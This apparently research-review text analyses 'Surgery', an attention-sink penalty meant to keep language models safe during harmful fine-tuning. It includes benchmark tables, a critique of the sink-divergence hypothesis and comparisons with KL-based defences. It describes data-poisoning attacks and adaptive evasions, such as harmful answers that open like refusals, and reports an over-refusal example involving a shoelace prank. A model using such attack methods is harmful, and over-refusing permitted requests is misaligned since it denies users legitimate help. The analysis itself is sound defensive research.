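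The penalty also gives no gradient to the final layer's V, O and MLP weights, which are trained only on the customer's data. This is because a head's attention depends on its own Q and K matrices and on everything in earlier layers, but not on its own V and O or on anything later. Guo's curvature measurements and Leong's first-token analysis both suggest that the last MLP is one place where fine-tuning weakens refusal. If Surgery protects refusal, it must do so by changing that MLP's input.

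### Benchmark results

Liu and colleagues compared Surgery with plain fine-tuning and six other defences that act during the customer's training. Lisa alternates between the customer's data and safety examples, SafeGrad removes the part of each update that conflicts with safety, and AsFT penalises movement away from a safe direction in weight space. Constrained SFT, from Qi's work on shallow alignment, protects the first few tokens. SPARD repeatedly moves the weights back into a region treated as safe, and DSS estimates the risk of each part of an answer as the model trains on it.

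In the default test, Liu and colleagues fine-tune Llama3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K with a harmful ratio of 0.1, setting λ to 300 and the learning rate to 5e-6. The first three columns are harmful scores:

| Method | BeaverTails | HarmBench | SorryBench | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 27.6 | 28.75 | 30.91 | 64.7% |
| Lisa | 14.8 | 20.75 | 22.73 | 69.5% |
| AsFT | 16.1 | 22.50 | 22.50 | 68.2% |
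| DSS | 16.8 | 24.50 | 25.68 | 57.1% |
| Constrained SFT | 17.6 | 21.25 | 28.41 | 67.6% |
| SafeGrad | 18.5 | 23.50 | 23.64 | 65.3% |
| SPARD | 20.6 | 30.00 | 27.73 | 68.2% |
| Surgery | 8.9 | 9.50 | 12.95 | 68.5% |

Surgery has the lowest harmful score on all three sets of prompts, and its accuracy is only one point below that of Lisa, the best of the other defences on BeaverTails. Surgery's lead is larger on HarmBench and SorryBench, which is encouraging because the provider's own examples come from neither benchmark.

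The tables give one score per setting, with no spread over repeated runs. On 1,000 test prompts, sampling error is about two points either way for scores in this range, and training adds more variation. The undefended model's harmful score was 24.4, 27.6, 24.7, 28.4 and 24.1 as the number of customer examples rose from 500 to 2,500 in steps of 500, with no trend. But Surgery beat Lisa by 3.7 to 8.2 points in all nine combinations of sample size and harmful ratio, so noise is very unlikely to explain its lead on Llama 3.

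On other models the picture is less even:

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | Best other defence | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 27.6 (64.7%) | Lisa, 14.8 (69.5%) | 8.9 (68.5%) |
| Gemma2-9B | 27.3 (77.0%) | SafeGrad, 9.5 (80.4%) | 8.2 (77.1%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3 (90.7%) | AsFT, 17.2 (90.8%) | 11.3 (89.7%) |

(The figures are harmful scores, with accuracy in brackets. Lisa also scored 17.2 on Qwen, but with lower accuracy.)

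Surgery's gain of 1.3 points on Gemma is within sampling error, and SafeGrad was 3.3 points more accurate, so a provider could reasonably prefer SafeGrad there. Surgery's harmful score was lower on Gemma than on the other two models. The gain was small because SafeGrad and DSS did much better on Gemma than on Llama. The score shows no sign that Gemma's two sink tokens and relatively small sink values made it a hard case for Surgery.

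Surgery also lowered the harmful score on the other two customer tasks. On SST2, the score fell from 34.2 to 9.4 and accuracy stayed at 94.5%. On AGNEWS, the score fell from 31.0 to 7.4, but accuracy dropped from 90.3% to 88.6%. The best harmful scores among the other defences were 16.1 on SST2 and 16.9 on AGNEWS.

Surgery adds little time or memory to fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning took 0.19 hours and 97.4 GB of GPU memory, and Surgery added 0.05 hours (three minutes) and 5.1 GB. Lisa took 0.42 hours and 148.5 GB, and SafeGrad took 1.47 hours. Only SPARD had a lower overhead than Surgery. If the two penalty batches were as large as the customer's batch, each step would process about three times as many examples. Time rose by only 26%, so the penalty batches are probably smaller. Most of the extra work depends on the length of the provider's examples, so the overhead should not grow much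 for a customer with longer texts.

### Learning rate and penalty strength

Surgery's good results depend on the learning rate. At 5e-5, ten times the default, its harmful score was 23.3 and its accuracy 6.2%. Plain fine-tuning also did badly (43.2 and 8.7%), and most defences lost nearly all their accuracy. The exception was AsFT, which did better than Surgery on both measures, with a harmful score of 19.3 and an accuracy of 71.7%.

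At a learning rate of 5e-7, Surgery's harmful score fell to 1.5, but its accuracy was only 19.4%, compared with 47.7% for plain fine-tuning. The optimiser, AdamW, may be one reason. It rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so if the penalty dominates the gradient, the task has little influence on the update. At the default rate, most heads may become negative early enough for the task to then drive the updates, whereas at a tenth of that rate the penalty may stay active for most of the run. Some of the accuracy gap could also come from formatting, if the model had not yet learned to present its final answer in the expected way.

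The effect of λ differs between the two models that Liu and colleagues tested:

| λ | Llama 3, harmful score | Llama 3, accuracy | Qwen2.5, harmful score | Qwen2.5, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.0 | 67.4% | 24.5 | 90.2% |
| 10 | 10.7 | 68.1% | 17.5 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 9.0 | 68.5% | 12.8 | 90.5% |
| 300 | 8.9 | 68.5% | 11.3 | 90.8% |
| 500 | 8.4 | 68.4% | 22.2 | 86.7% |

On Llama 3, the exact value of λ hardly matters above 100. We would expect this from a one-sided penalty, since λ has no effect on a head once its sink divergence is negative, and more than 96% of heads had negative sink divergence after Surgery. On Qwen, raising λ from 300 to 500 nearly doubled the harmful score and lowered accuracy by four points. Both got worse, which suggests that training became unstable, though it could also be one bad run.

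A provider would therefore have to tune λ for each model using a simulated attack, and the safe range may extend only a little above the best value. The paper is also inconsistent about Gemma's setting. Its main comparison implies λ = 300, but a later table labels the same scores λ = 500. The label is probably a mistake, because the Llama scores beside it match the run at 300.

### Added safety or preserved safety

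Surgery also lowers the harmful score when the customer's data contains nothing harmful. Comparing each method with its own result on clean GSM8K data shows how much the attack added:

| Method | No harmful data | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | Increase from 0 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 15.1 | 27.6 | 28.0 | 12.5 |
| SPARD | 12.4 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| SafeGrad | 13.1 | 18.5 | 18.2 | 5.4 |
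| Constrained SFT | 13.5 | 17.6 | 22.3 | 4.1 |
| Lisa | 11.3 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 3.5 |
| Surgery | 5.5 | 8.9 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| DSS | 13.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| AsFT | 15.0 | 16.1 | 17.2 | 1.1 |

By this measure, Surgery resists the attack about as well as Lisa and DSS, but less well than AsFT. Surgery leads Lisa by 5.9 points with harmful data, but it already leads by 5.8 points without harmful data.

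Liu and colleagues point out that Surgery's harmful score rises by only 0.5 points when the harmful ratio goes from 0.05 to 0.2, which adds 150 harmful examples. But the first 50 harmful examples, which take the ratio from 0 to 0.05, had already raised the score by 3.3 points.

The runs at the lowest learning rate, 5e-7, also suggest that the penalty makes the model safer than it was before the customer's training began. The model changes little at this rate, and plain fine-tuning and the other six defences all had harmful scores between 12.3 and 15.3, even with harmful data. The original Llama model therefore probably scores near that range, far above Surgery's 1.5.

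This may not matter to a provider, whose users experience the final harmful score, but it does matter for explaining the result. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to heads that no longer learn harmful patterns from the customer's data, which cannot account for an improvement when the data contains none. The penalty might instead make the model more cautious in general, or less able to write any long answer to a harmful prompt. Training with the penalty alone, without any customer data, would help separate these possibilities.

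### Over-refusal

A more cautious model may also refuse harmless requests. The preprint has no test for this. Its accuracy scores come from mathematics problems, film reviews and news articles, which few models would refuse. A suitable test would use harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) averages the attack success rate on harmful benchmarks with the refusal rate on harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything scores 50% rather than the perfect 0% it would get on attack success alone.

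Surgery may cause over-refusal, because its penalty compares harmful answers with refusals on harmful prompts only, and the objective contains no harmless prompts except the customer's own. Liu and colleagues present as a success one example in which the prompt asks how to tie someone's shoelaces together without their noticing. Models trained with plain fine-tuning or any of the six other defences gave instructions, which the classifier labelled as non-violent unethical behaviour. Surgery's model refused because the other person had not consented. Many users would find that refusal excessive, but it improves the model's harmful score.

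### Strength of the attack

The default attack is mild, since it leaves the undefended model with a harmful score of only 27.6. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), harmful fine-tuning gave undefended models an average score of 70.7. Lisa lowered this only to 52.45, whereas it nearly halved the harmful score in Liu's experiments. The settings differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a defence can look good against a weak attack and still fail against a strong one. Surgery was tested near that level of difficulty only in the run at the highest learning rate, where it lost much of its advantage.

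Liu's team also drew the attack and the penalty examples from the same source. A more demanding experiment would take them from different datasets.

Surgery measures sink divergence only on the provider's examples, which are ordinary harmful questions with direct answers. An adaptive attacker could try to exploit this by uploading harmful answers that open like refusals, or by writing the requests in another language or a simple code. The heads might then satisfy the penalty on the provider's examples but behave differently on the attacker's. Surgery might still work, but the preprint includes no such attack.

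### The missing refusal baseline

The simplest way to use the provider's refusals would be to mix them into the customer's training data. Liu and colleagues do not report this baseline, so it is unclear how much the penalty adds to what the refusals could do by themselves. Lisa is fairly close to this baseline because it alternates between training on safety examples and training on the customer's data. Surgery did better than Lisa on all three models.

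Other evidence suggests that plain mixing is not a particularly strong defence. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won et al., 2026) tested SafeInstr, which mixes in safety examples, on benign customer data. It averaged attack success over direct harmful requests and three jailbreak methods. For Llama-3.1-8B, trained on mathematics problems, SafeInstr lowered the average from 9.3% to 6.2%. After training on GSM8K, it raised the average from 3.6% to 6.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.4% to 8.5% for Gemma-2-9B.

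*Selective Generalization*, a forum post on the same trade-off, also found that adding alignment data to the training mix was not enough to prevent misalignment. A simple penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions on the alignment data and those of the original model worked better than more sophisticated methods. That penalty would be a more informative baseline for Surgery than mixing, because it uses the same refusals and adds only one term to the loss.

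### Replication

Surgery, by Liu and colleagues, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. The conference abstract repeats the preprint's main gains of 5.90, 11.25 and 9.55 points on the three sets of harmful prompts. The code is public.

Other teams have not yet filled the gaps. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues compared their method with ten other defences, but not with Surgery. *SLDR* (2026), a defence paper from the same month, also leaves Surgery out of its comparisons. In *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a community project run by Hugging Face and AlphaXiv, coding agents try to reproduce the main claims of every paper at the conference, but no attempt at Surgery seems to have been published yet.

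Independent tests are important because results for the other defences vary widely between papers. Liu's and Kim's teams both fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K. In Liu's experiments, AsFT had the highest accuracy of any method, 82.5%, while Lisa's harmful score of 32.2 was worse than with no defence. In Kim's, AsFT reached only 36.6% accuracy, about half that of plain fine-tuning, and Lisa had the lowest attack success rate. Kim's team used adapters for both methods and had no harmful examples in the training data, which may explain much of the reversal. Even so, rankings can depend heavily on the setup, and every published comparison that includes Surgery comes from the team that designed it. A default run takes less than 15 minutes on Liu's hardware, so another team could repeat the main comparison with several random seeds, and add a test of over-refusal, without much computing time.

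## Whether the sign of sink divergence identifies harmful heads

Liu and colleagues penalise only positive sink divergence because of what they call the separable sink divergence hypothesis. It states that the sign of dₕ separates the attention heads that learn harmful patterns during fine-tuning from the other heads. Calling heads with dₕ above zero positive and the others negative, their argument has three premises:

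- P1: A higher harmful ratio in the customer's data makes the fine-tuned model more harmful.
- P2: A higher harmful ratio also makes more heads positive.
- P3: Disabling positive heads in the fine-tuned model makes it less harmful, and disabling negative heads makes it more harmful.

Liu and colleagues conclude that positive heads play a causal role in learning and amplifying harmful behaviour. This conclusion is about individual heads, but P1 and P2 are about totals for the whole model. Only P3 comes from an experiment that intervenes on heads, so the argument depends mostly on P3.

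### More harmful data and more positive heads

P1 is not in doubt. With Lisa, for example, the harmful score rose from 11.3 without harmful data to 20.1 at a harmful ratio of 0.4.

The evidence for P2 is much thinner. Liu and colleagues give exact head counts at different harmful ratios only for Lisa. As the harmful ratio rose from 0 to 0.5, the number of positive heads in Llama3-8B-Instruct went from 553 to 580 out of 1,024, a net increase of 27 heads, or 2.6% of the total. More than half the heads were positive when the customer's data contained nothing harmful, so harmful customer data cannot explain the sign of most positive heads. Positive heads might still be the most prone to learn harm later, but showing this would require evidence that a head's sign before fine-tuning predicts how much the head changes.

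Any measure that can be positive or negative divides heads into two groups, and the groups will be about equal in size if its values are centred near zero. The two distinct groups of about equal size that Liu and colleagues describe therefore matter only if heads just above zero behave differently from heads just below it. The effect of answer length, described earlier, is one reason to doubt that zero is a meaningful boundary.

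A count also ignores how far each head moved. Suppose 100 heads have sink divergences spread evenly between −0.01 and 0. If fine-tuning raises each one by 0.0027, 27 of them become positive, although no head has changed in any important way. The average size of the change would be more informative than the number of heads that crossed zero.

The number of positive heads is also a poor guide to harmfulness across methods. With Lisa, the harmful score rose by about nine points while the count rose by fewer than 30. Surgery left 30 heads positive, over 500 fewer than Lisa, but its harmful score in the default test was only 5.9 points lower. The two methods differ in other ways, so this does not rule out a causal link, but it does suggest that the number of positive heads does not determine the score.

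Liu and colleagues argue that harmfulness and the number of positive heads are causally connected because they rise together. But the harmful training data causes both to rise. Fine-tuning on it changes the weights, which affect both the model's answers and its attention. The two measures could therefore rise together even if the changes in attention had no effect on the answers.

Raising the harmful ratio also changes the subject and format of the data. With 1,000 examples, going from 0 to 0.5 replaces 500 mathematics problems with 500 harmful questions answered in ordinary prose. A useful control would replace the same 500 problems with harmless questions and prose answers of similar length. If the number of positive heads again rose by about 27, the rise could not be attributed to harm.

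### Disabling the two groups of heads

For P3, Liu and colleagues set the outputs of varying numbers of positive or negative heads to zero and measured how harmful the model became. Their preprint reports the result inconsistently. The sentence reporting it says that disabling more positive heads "leads to an increase in harmfulness" and that disabling more negative heads leads to a decrease, but the figure caption, the introduction and the statement of the hypothesis all say the opposite about positive heads.

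The sentence is probably a slip, since the next one treats positive heads as the source of harmful behaviour. But the reversed result could still make sense. If sinks are no-ops, a positive head is more active on refusals than on harmful answers, and removing it might well make refusals less likely. The conference version's abstract mentions only the joint rise in P1 and P2, and its lay summary refers to "harmful-associated attention heads" without describing the ablation. Neither settles the question, but anyone could repeat the experiment with the public code.

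If the caption is right, the result is some evidence that the sign identifies harmful heads. General damage to the model could explain a lower harmful score, but it would not easily explain why disabling the same number of negative heads raised the score. Each group is therefore a control for the other, but only a partial one, because the groups may differ in other ways, such as which layers they are in or how large their outputs are.

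A random control would help separate these effects. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used one in *SafeEvo* when they looked for the neurons behind refusal in base models. Removing the neurons they found, less than 1% of the model, raised the attack success rate of Llama-3-8B from 48.4% to 91.2%, while removing a random set of the same size raised it much less. Liu and colleagues do not describe a comparison with random heads.

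Disabling random heads as a control is especially important here because even crude changes to a fine-tuned model can lower its harmful score. The abstract of *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to repair models after harmful fine-tuning, reports that adding purely random perturbations to the weights could undo the harmful behaviour, though the model became somewhat worse at the customer's task. A drop in harmfulness after disabling positive heads would therefore be stronger evidence if disabling random heads did not produce the same drop and if task accuracy stayed high. Liu and colleagues discuss only the ablation's effect on harmfulness.

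### Heads that act and heads that learn

Even a clean version of P3 would not show which heads learned harmful behaviour, because ablation measures what a head contributes to the current model, while the hypothesis is about what changed during fine-tuning.

Suppose one head helps the model write long lists of instructions, and the customer's fine-tuning doesn't change it. Disabling this head would make detailed harmful answers less common, but also detailed recipes and repair guides. A second head might change a great deal during fine-tuning but have little visible effect when disabled, because other heads compensate. Ablation would then identify the first head as harmful, although only the second changed during fine-tuning.

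*Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern that sparse subnetworks found after fine-tuning may correlate with the new behaviour without being necessary for it.

A more direct test would be to intervene during training. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, did this for a related problem, the loss of general ability during safety training. They scored each head by how much safety training seemed likely to conflict with the model's other abilities, then skipped the high-conflict heads when updating the weights. This substantially reduced the loss of ability without making the model less safe. Because the intervention kept those heads from changing, the result is some evidence of where change does damage.

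The corresponding experiment for sink divergence would need three runs of harmful fine-tuning on the same data. The first would freeze the weights of, say, 200 positive heads, the second those of 200 negative heads, and the third those of 200 random heads. If the sign identifies the heads that learn harmful behaviour, freezing the positive heads should protect the model best. A null result would be harder to interpret, since the model could learn the behaviour in other heads or in the MLP layers. The researchers would also have to choose the positive and negative heads before training, because a head's sign can change as training proceeds.

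### A different statistic with a similar effect

The strongest test of the hypothesis is in the preprint's own appendix, where Liu and colleagues compare sink divergence with a statistic they call harmful divergence. It uses a head's activations instead of its attention weights. Let cₕ(x) be the activation vector of head h on a text x. Over N pairs, each with a harmful answer x′ᵢ and a refusal x″ᵢ to the same prompt, harmful divergence is

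kₕ = (1/N) Σᵢ (‖cₕ(x′ᵢ)‖ − ‖cₕ(x″ᵢ)‖)

where ‖c‖ is the length of the vector. A positive kₕ means that the head's activation is larger on harmful answers than on refusals. The statistic ignores direction. If a head's activation is (3, 4) on the harmful answer and (4, −3) on the refusal, both vectors have length 5 and kₕ is zero, even though the vectors are perpendicular.

The signs of kₕ and dₕ differ in 508 of Llama's heads (see the section on attention sinks). About half the heads with positive harmful divergence therefore have negative sink divergence, and vice versa.

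Liu and colleagues then replaced dₕ with kₕ in Surgery's objective and left the rest unchanged. They call this version HarmfulDiSP and tried seven values of λ. The table gives the best setting for each model:

| Method | Llama 3, harmful score | Llama 3, accuracy | Gemma 2, harmful score | Gemma 2, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 27.6 | 64.7% | 27.3 | 77.0% |
| HarmfulDiSP, λ = 1,000 | 9.4 | 69.3% | 12.4 | 81.3% |
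| HarmfulDiSP, λ = 1,200 | 10.4 | 68.8% | 11.6 | 81.0% |
| Surgery | 8.9 | 68.5% | 8.2 | 77.1% |

On Llama 3, the half-point difference between Surgery and HarmfulDiSP is well within sampling error, and HarmfulDiSP's harmful score of 9.4 is far below Lisa's 14.8, the best among the six other defences. On Gemma 2, Surgery's harmful score is 3.4 points lower than HarmfulDiSP's, which is probably a real difference, but its accuracy is also 3.9 points lower. HarmfulDiSP depended more on λ on Gemma 2, where its harmful score at λ = 50 was 33.6, worse than with no defence.

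The HarmfulDiSP and Surgery penalties work about equally well on Llama, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the sign of dₕ picks out the right heads. If it did, HarmfulDiSP would begin by penalising about 250 of the wrong heads and leaving about 250 of the right ones unpenalised, so it should protect the model much less than Surgery does.

The two penalties may push the heads in opposite directions. HarmfulDiSP makes heads less active on harmful answers relative to refusals, whereas Surgery makes them more active if the sink is a no-op. The two statistics are only loosely related, but it would still be odd for such different penalties to protect the model by suppressing the same harmful heads.

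Perhaps each penalty forces the model to keep treating harmful answers and refusals differently, and it matters little which internal difference the penalty uses. Both penalties are computed on the provider's harmful answers and refusals and affect heads throughout the network. This is speculation, but it would explain why a statistic as crude as kₕ works.

The hypothesis could still be correct. The heads that matter could be the 250 or so that are positive on both measures. If so, a penalty on those heads alone should work as well as Surgery. Or HarmfulDiSP might lower sink divergence as a side effect, because a change in one head alters the input to every later layer. Liu and colleagues could test the second explanation by computing dₕ after training with HarmfulDiSP, but they do not report this measurement.

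Their own explanation is that harmful divergence is a less suitable target because more heads remain positive after training. With HarmfulDiSP, 166 heads in Llama and 85 in Gemma still had positive harmful divergence, while with Surgery only 30 and 26 still had positive sink divergence. They conclude that harmful divergence is "suboptimal for effectively separating attention heads into distinct groups".

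These counts show that gradient descent changed the sign of dₕ in more heads than it did for kₕ. That may be a practical reason to prefer Surgery, but a statistic that is easier to change is not necessarily better at identifying harmful heads. The counts also do not match the differences in harmful score well. HarmfulDiSP left 136 more heads positive than Surgery in Llama, about 13% of the total, and its harmful score was 0.5 points worse. In Gemma, the difference was 59 of 672 heads, or 9%, but the score was 3.4 points worse. If the remaining positive heads caused the gap in harmful score, we would expect a larger gap in Llama.

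A better test would change only the sign. For each head, let sₕ be +1 or −1 and use the penalty

(λ/|H|) · Σₕ ReLU(sₕdₕ)

Setting every sₕ to +1 gives Surgery. If the hypothesis is right, setting every sₕ to −1, which pushes heads towards positive sink divergence, should make the model more harmful or at least fail to protect it. A third version would fix each sₕ at random before training. If all three lowered the harmful score by about the same amount, the sign of sink divergence would have no special connection to harm.

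The redundancy of refusal might explain why different targets work. In *SafeEvo*, Yu and colleagues ran several independent searches for refusal circuits in the same checkpoint of a Llama model during safety training. Each circuit could produce refusals without the rest of the MLP neurons, but the average overlap between two circuits was only 0.26 (the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either). If the circuits are equal in size, each pair shared about 41% of its neurons. This is far more than chance would produce for such small sets, but it still means that a search can find one refusal circuit and miss others. If harmful behaviour is redundant in a similar way, many different interventions could disrupt it, and the success of one would not identify the heads responsible.

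### The shift to negative values

Liu and colleagues also report that more than 96% of heads had negative sink divergence after Surgery. In layer 15, every head attended to the sink more on refusals than on harmful answers. They take this as a sign that the heads had become more likely to retain information related to refusals.

The penalty rewards negative sink divergence, so with λ = 300 we would expect gradient descent to make most heads negative. The result confirms that the optimisation worked, but it would look the same whether or not the positive heads had anything to do with harm.

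*Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (He and Hu, 2026) describes an attention statistic that improved under training while the behaviour it was supposed to measure did not. To study how models learn from examples in a prompt, He and Hu measured the distance between a model's attention when the examples had correct labels and its attention when the labels were shuffled. A model that uses the examples should react to the shuffling, so they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with an extra term that rewarded a larger distance.

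The distance rose from 0.516 to 1.413, close to the maximum of √2. But on their main test, the model did no better with correct examples than with shuffled ones. Its accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell from 37.1% to 27.9%, close to guessing. The model's attention had become much sharper but now often went to punctuation and formatting. The token with the most attention was a label 58% of the time before training and 26% afterwards.

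On the main test, models trained without the extra term also did almost equally well with correct and shuffled examples, so there was little behaviour there to preserve. On an easier test, the model with the extra term used correct labels more than any other model. He and Hu also studied only one base model, but their experiment does show that a model can have a nearly perfect value on an attention statistic and still be worse.

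With Surgery, by contrast, the harmful score fell along with the statistic, which is evidence that the whole procedure works. The HarmfulDiSP result makes this much weaker evidence that the procedure works by turning positive heads negative.

### Early layers

Liu and colleagues sum sink divergence over the heads in each layer. They find that, after Surgery, the total is negative in every layer of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 but closer to zero in the early layers. They infer that harmfulness is harder to suppress in early layers and that these layers contribute more to learning from harmful examples.

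The penalty does not push heads whose sink divergence is already negative, so how far below zero a layer's sink divergence ends up does not measure how hard the layer was to suppress.

A weak sink also limits how negative dₕ can be. Because sink values cannot be below zero, dₕ cannot be lower than −αₕ(X_r). The lower limit is −0.1 for a head that gives the sink 10% of its attention on refusals, and −0.8 for one that gives it 80%. If the low sink value of Llama 3's first head in layer 1, mentioned earlier, is typical of early layers, those layers' totals would be closer to zero for reasons unrelated to harm.

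The optimiser also has fewer weights through which it can change attention in early layers. It can change attention in layer 30 through the weights of all 29 layers before it, while the first layer has none before it.

To support their interpretation, Liu and colleagues compare it with seven studies that looked for the layers most important to safety. By their summary, the studies found:

| How the study ranked layers | Layers it ranked highest |
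|---|---|
| Size of the gradient on harmful examples | Roughly the first 20 |
| Loss of safety after perturbing parts of a layer | Early to middle, such as 0–12 |
| Attack success after switching off safety neurons | First 10 in Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| Difference between hidden states on normal and malicious prompts | 6–14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 6–12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Accuracy of a probe that detects harmful answers | Around 10 |
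| Reduction in harm after intervening on neurons | 8–11 |
| Changes in weights after perturbation | Early in Llama-2-7B, middle and final in Gemma2-9B, final in Qwen2-7B |

Most of these results favour early and middle layers, so Liu and colleagues call them largely consistent. But early and middle layers make up most of a network (the first 20 layers are 63% of a 32-layer model), so a randomly chosen layer would usually be one of them. The last row also fits poorly, since it favours later layers in Gemma and Qwen, the families of two of Surgery's three test models.

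The rankings can differ even for a single model. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses differences between benign and harmful prompts to place the safety-relevant layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat at 12–22, whereas another study in the table ranked the same model's first ten layers highest. As with safety heads, which layers are identified depends on the selection rule.

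Most of these studies look for layers that detect harm or support refusal, which need not be the layers where a model learns harmful behaviour. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, come closer to studying what training changed. They copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training, and counted how many harmful requests the hybrids refused. They ran a search that added four-layer blocks of MLP weights one at a time, using two pairs of models and three sets of prompts. Layers 8–11 came first in all six combinations.

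That supports a role for layers somewhat before the middle, but not for the earliest ones. In a larger test on one pair of models, copying all the weights of the first five layers produced refusals to 8 of 100 harmful requests, the same number as copying the middle five or the last five. Even when Zong and colleagues copied only the MLP weights of layers 8–11, they got just 13 refusals, so the effect is only modestly concentrated in those layers.

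The same test showed a much larger difference between types of weights, with 61 refusals after copying all the MLP weights and 8 after copying all the attention weights. The test used prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered, so it measures what safety training added, not what harmful fine-tuning changes. Cao's adapters showed that changes to attention weights can still weaken refusal. But if most of what safety training adds is in the MLPs, a statistic computed only from attention weights measures it indirectly at best.

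## Regularisers applied during the customer's fine-tuning

Most of the regularisers that compete with Surgery penalise the customer's training for changing some property of the aligned model, such as the probabilities of certain tokens, the weights or the hidden states. The provider also has to choose which inputs to measure the change on. The customer's own examples are already available, but the model is supposed to learn from them, so the penalty can interfere with the task. A penalty measured on the provider's harmful prompts interferes less, but it may not protect against requests that look very different from those prompts.

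### Output probabilities

A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the aligned model's next-token probabilities and the tuned model's. Suppose the aligned model opens its answer to a harmful prompt with "I" 95% of the time and "Sure" 5% of the time, and the customer's data contains an answer to that prompt that opens with "Sure". Let q be the tuned model's probability of "Sure". For this token alone, training minimises

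−log q + λ [0.95 log(0.95 / (1 − q)) + 0.05 log(0.05 / q)]

Setting the slope to zero gives

q = (1 + 0.05λ) / (1 + λ)

This is a weighted average of 1, which would fit the training example perfectly, and 0.05, the aligned model's value. Without a penalty, q goes to 1. It falls to 0.53 at λ = 1, 0.14 at λ = 10 and 0.06 at λ = 100.

The same formula applies to harmless changes. If a customer wants every answer to open with "Result", and the aligned model gives that word a probability of 5%, λ = 10 limits its probability after fine-tuning to 14% as well. A KL penalty on the customer's examples therefore needs a way to distinguish harmful changes from useful ones.

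Constrained SFT, which Qi and colleagues designed to protect the first few tokens, relies on position. If r is the tuned model's probability of a training token divided by the aligned model's, the loss for the token at position t is

−(2/βₜ) log sigmoid(βₜ log r)

The gradient of Qi and colleagues' loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient for each token multiplied by 2 / (1 + r^βₜ), where r is the token's probability in the model being fine-tuned divided by its probability in the aligned model. The multiplier starts at 1 because r is 1 before training. Once a token has become ten times as probable as it was in the aligned model, the multiplier is 0.89 if βₜ is 0.1, but only 0.02 if βₜ is 2, so the token then contributes very little to further training. Qi and colleagues use a higher βₜ for the first five tokens than for the rest. The method needs a copy of the aligned model but no safety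 examples.

Other teams have had mixed results with Constrained SFT. In *Safety Anchor*, where it is called DeepAlign, it lowered the average harmful score of Llama-3.1-8B from 70.7 to 25.1. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of the same model on GSM8K, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. With Constrained SFT, the model still gave harmful answers to 78.5% of HarmBench prompts, compared with 87.0% without a defence. Qwen2.5-7B hardly learned the task. Its accuracy was 56.0%, about the same as before fine-tuning, whereas plain fine-tuning raised it to 81.7%. This was probably because the customer's answers opened differently from Qwen's own, but Llama had no such problem.

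Wang and colleagues' method, PACT, selects particular tokens instead of positions. They had an aligned model answer harmful prompts, then compared its next-token probabilities with those of its base model at every position in the answers. The 50 tokens whose probability had risen most on average became the safety tokens. The top ten were "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

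The team tested these tokens by changing the scores that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave them. Adding 5 to each score cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting random tokens had little effect. However, preventing the model from producing the safety tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%. The tokens are therefore enough to produce refusals, but the model can usually avoid harmful answers without them. Such a large boost to words like "cannot" would probably make the model refuse many harmless requests too.

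PACT adds a KL penalty on the safety tokens at every position of the customer's answers, with more weight on tokens whose probability differed most between the aligned and base models. The paper doesn't make clear whether the tuned model's probabilities are rescaled to sum to one over the safety tokens. This matters because the penalty directly protects refusals only if they are not rescaled. Suppose "I" and "cannot" are the only safety tokens, and the aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.90, "cannot" 0.05 and "Sure" 0.05. Fine-tuning changes these to 0.09, 0.005 and 0.905, so the model now nearly always opens with "Sure". With rescaling, the penalty stays the same because the ratio of "I" to "cannot" has not changed. Without rescaling, it rises by log 10, or about 2.3.

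A further problem is that the aligned model is a poor reference on harmful training examples. To predict the next token, it reads the harmful answer so far, and aligned models readily continue such answers. PACT therefore mixes in the scores that the aligned model gives when it sees the answer without the customer's prompt:

z = (1 − c) · z_with prompt + c · z_without prompt

The mixing weight c is meant to increase when the harmful context has made the tuned model less certain among the safety tokens. It is the sigmoid of the difference between two numbers in [0, 1], so it can only range from 0.27 to 0.73. PACT therefore blends the two predictions substantially even on harmless examples, although the blending fades later in the answer.

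Wang and colleagues added the components one at a time for Qwen2.5-7B on AGNEWS. The last two columns give attack success on two sets of harmful prompts:

| Penalty | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| KL on all tokens | 36.7% | 73.0% |
| Safety tokens only | 25.9% | 69.0% |
| With weights | 18.9% | 51.5% |
| With the prompt-free reference | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| With the fade-out | 5.8% | 13.5% |

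On HarmBench, the prompt-free reference brought the biggest improvement, and restricting the penalty to the safety tokens made only a small difference. The team did not combine the prompt-free reference with a penalty on all tokens, so it is unclear how much the choice of tokens matters with that reference.

The complete method lowered the HarmBench attack success rate from 87.0% to zero on Llama-3.1-8B, with no loss of accuracy on GSM8K. It was less successful on Qwen2.5-7B, where the rate fell from 94.5% to 29.5%, still above the 7.0% measured before fine-tuning.

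### Weights and gradients

Lisa limits how far the weights can move between periods of safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, alternate between two objectives:

on safety data: minimise f_safe(w) + (ρ/2) ‖w − w_last‖²

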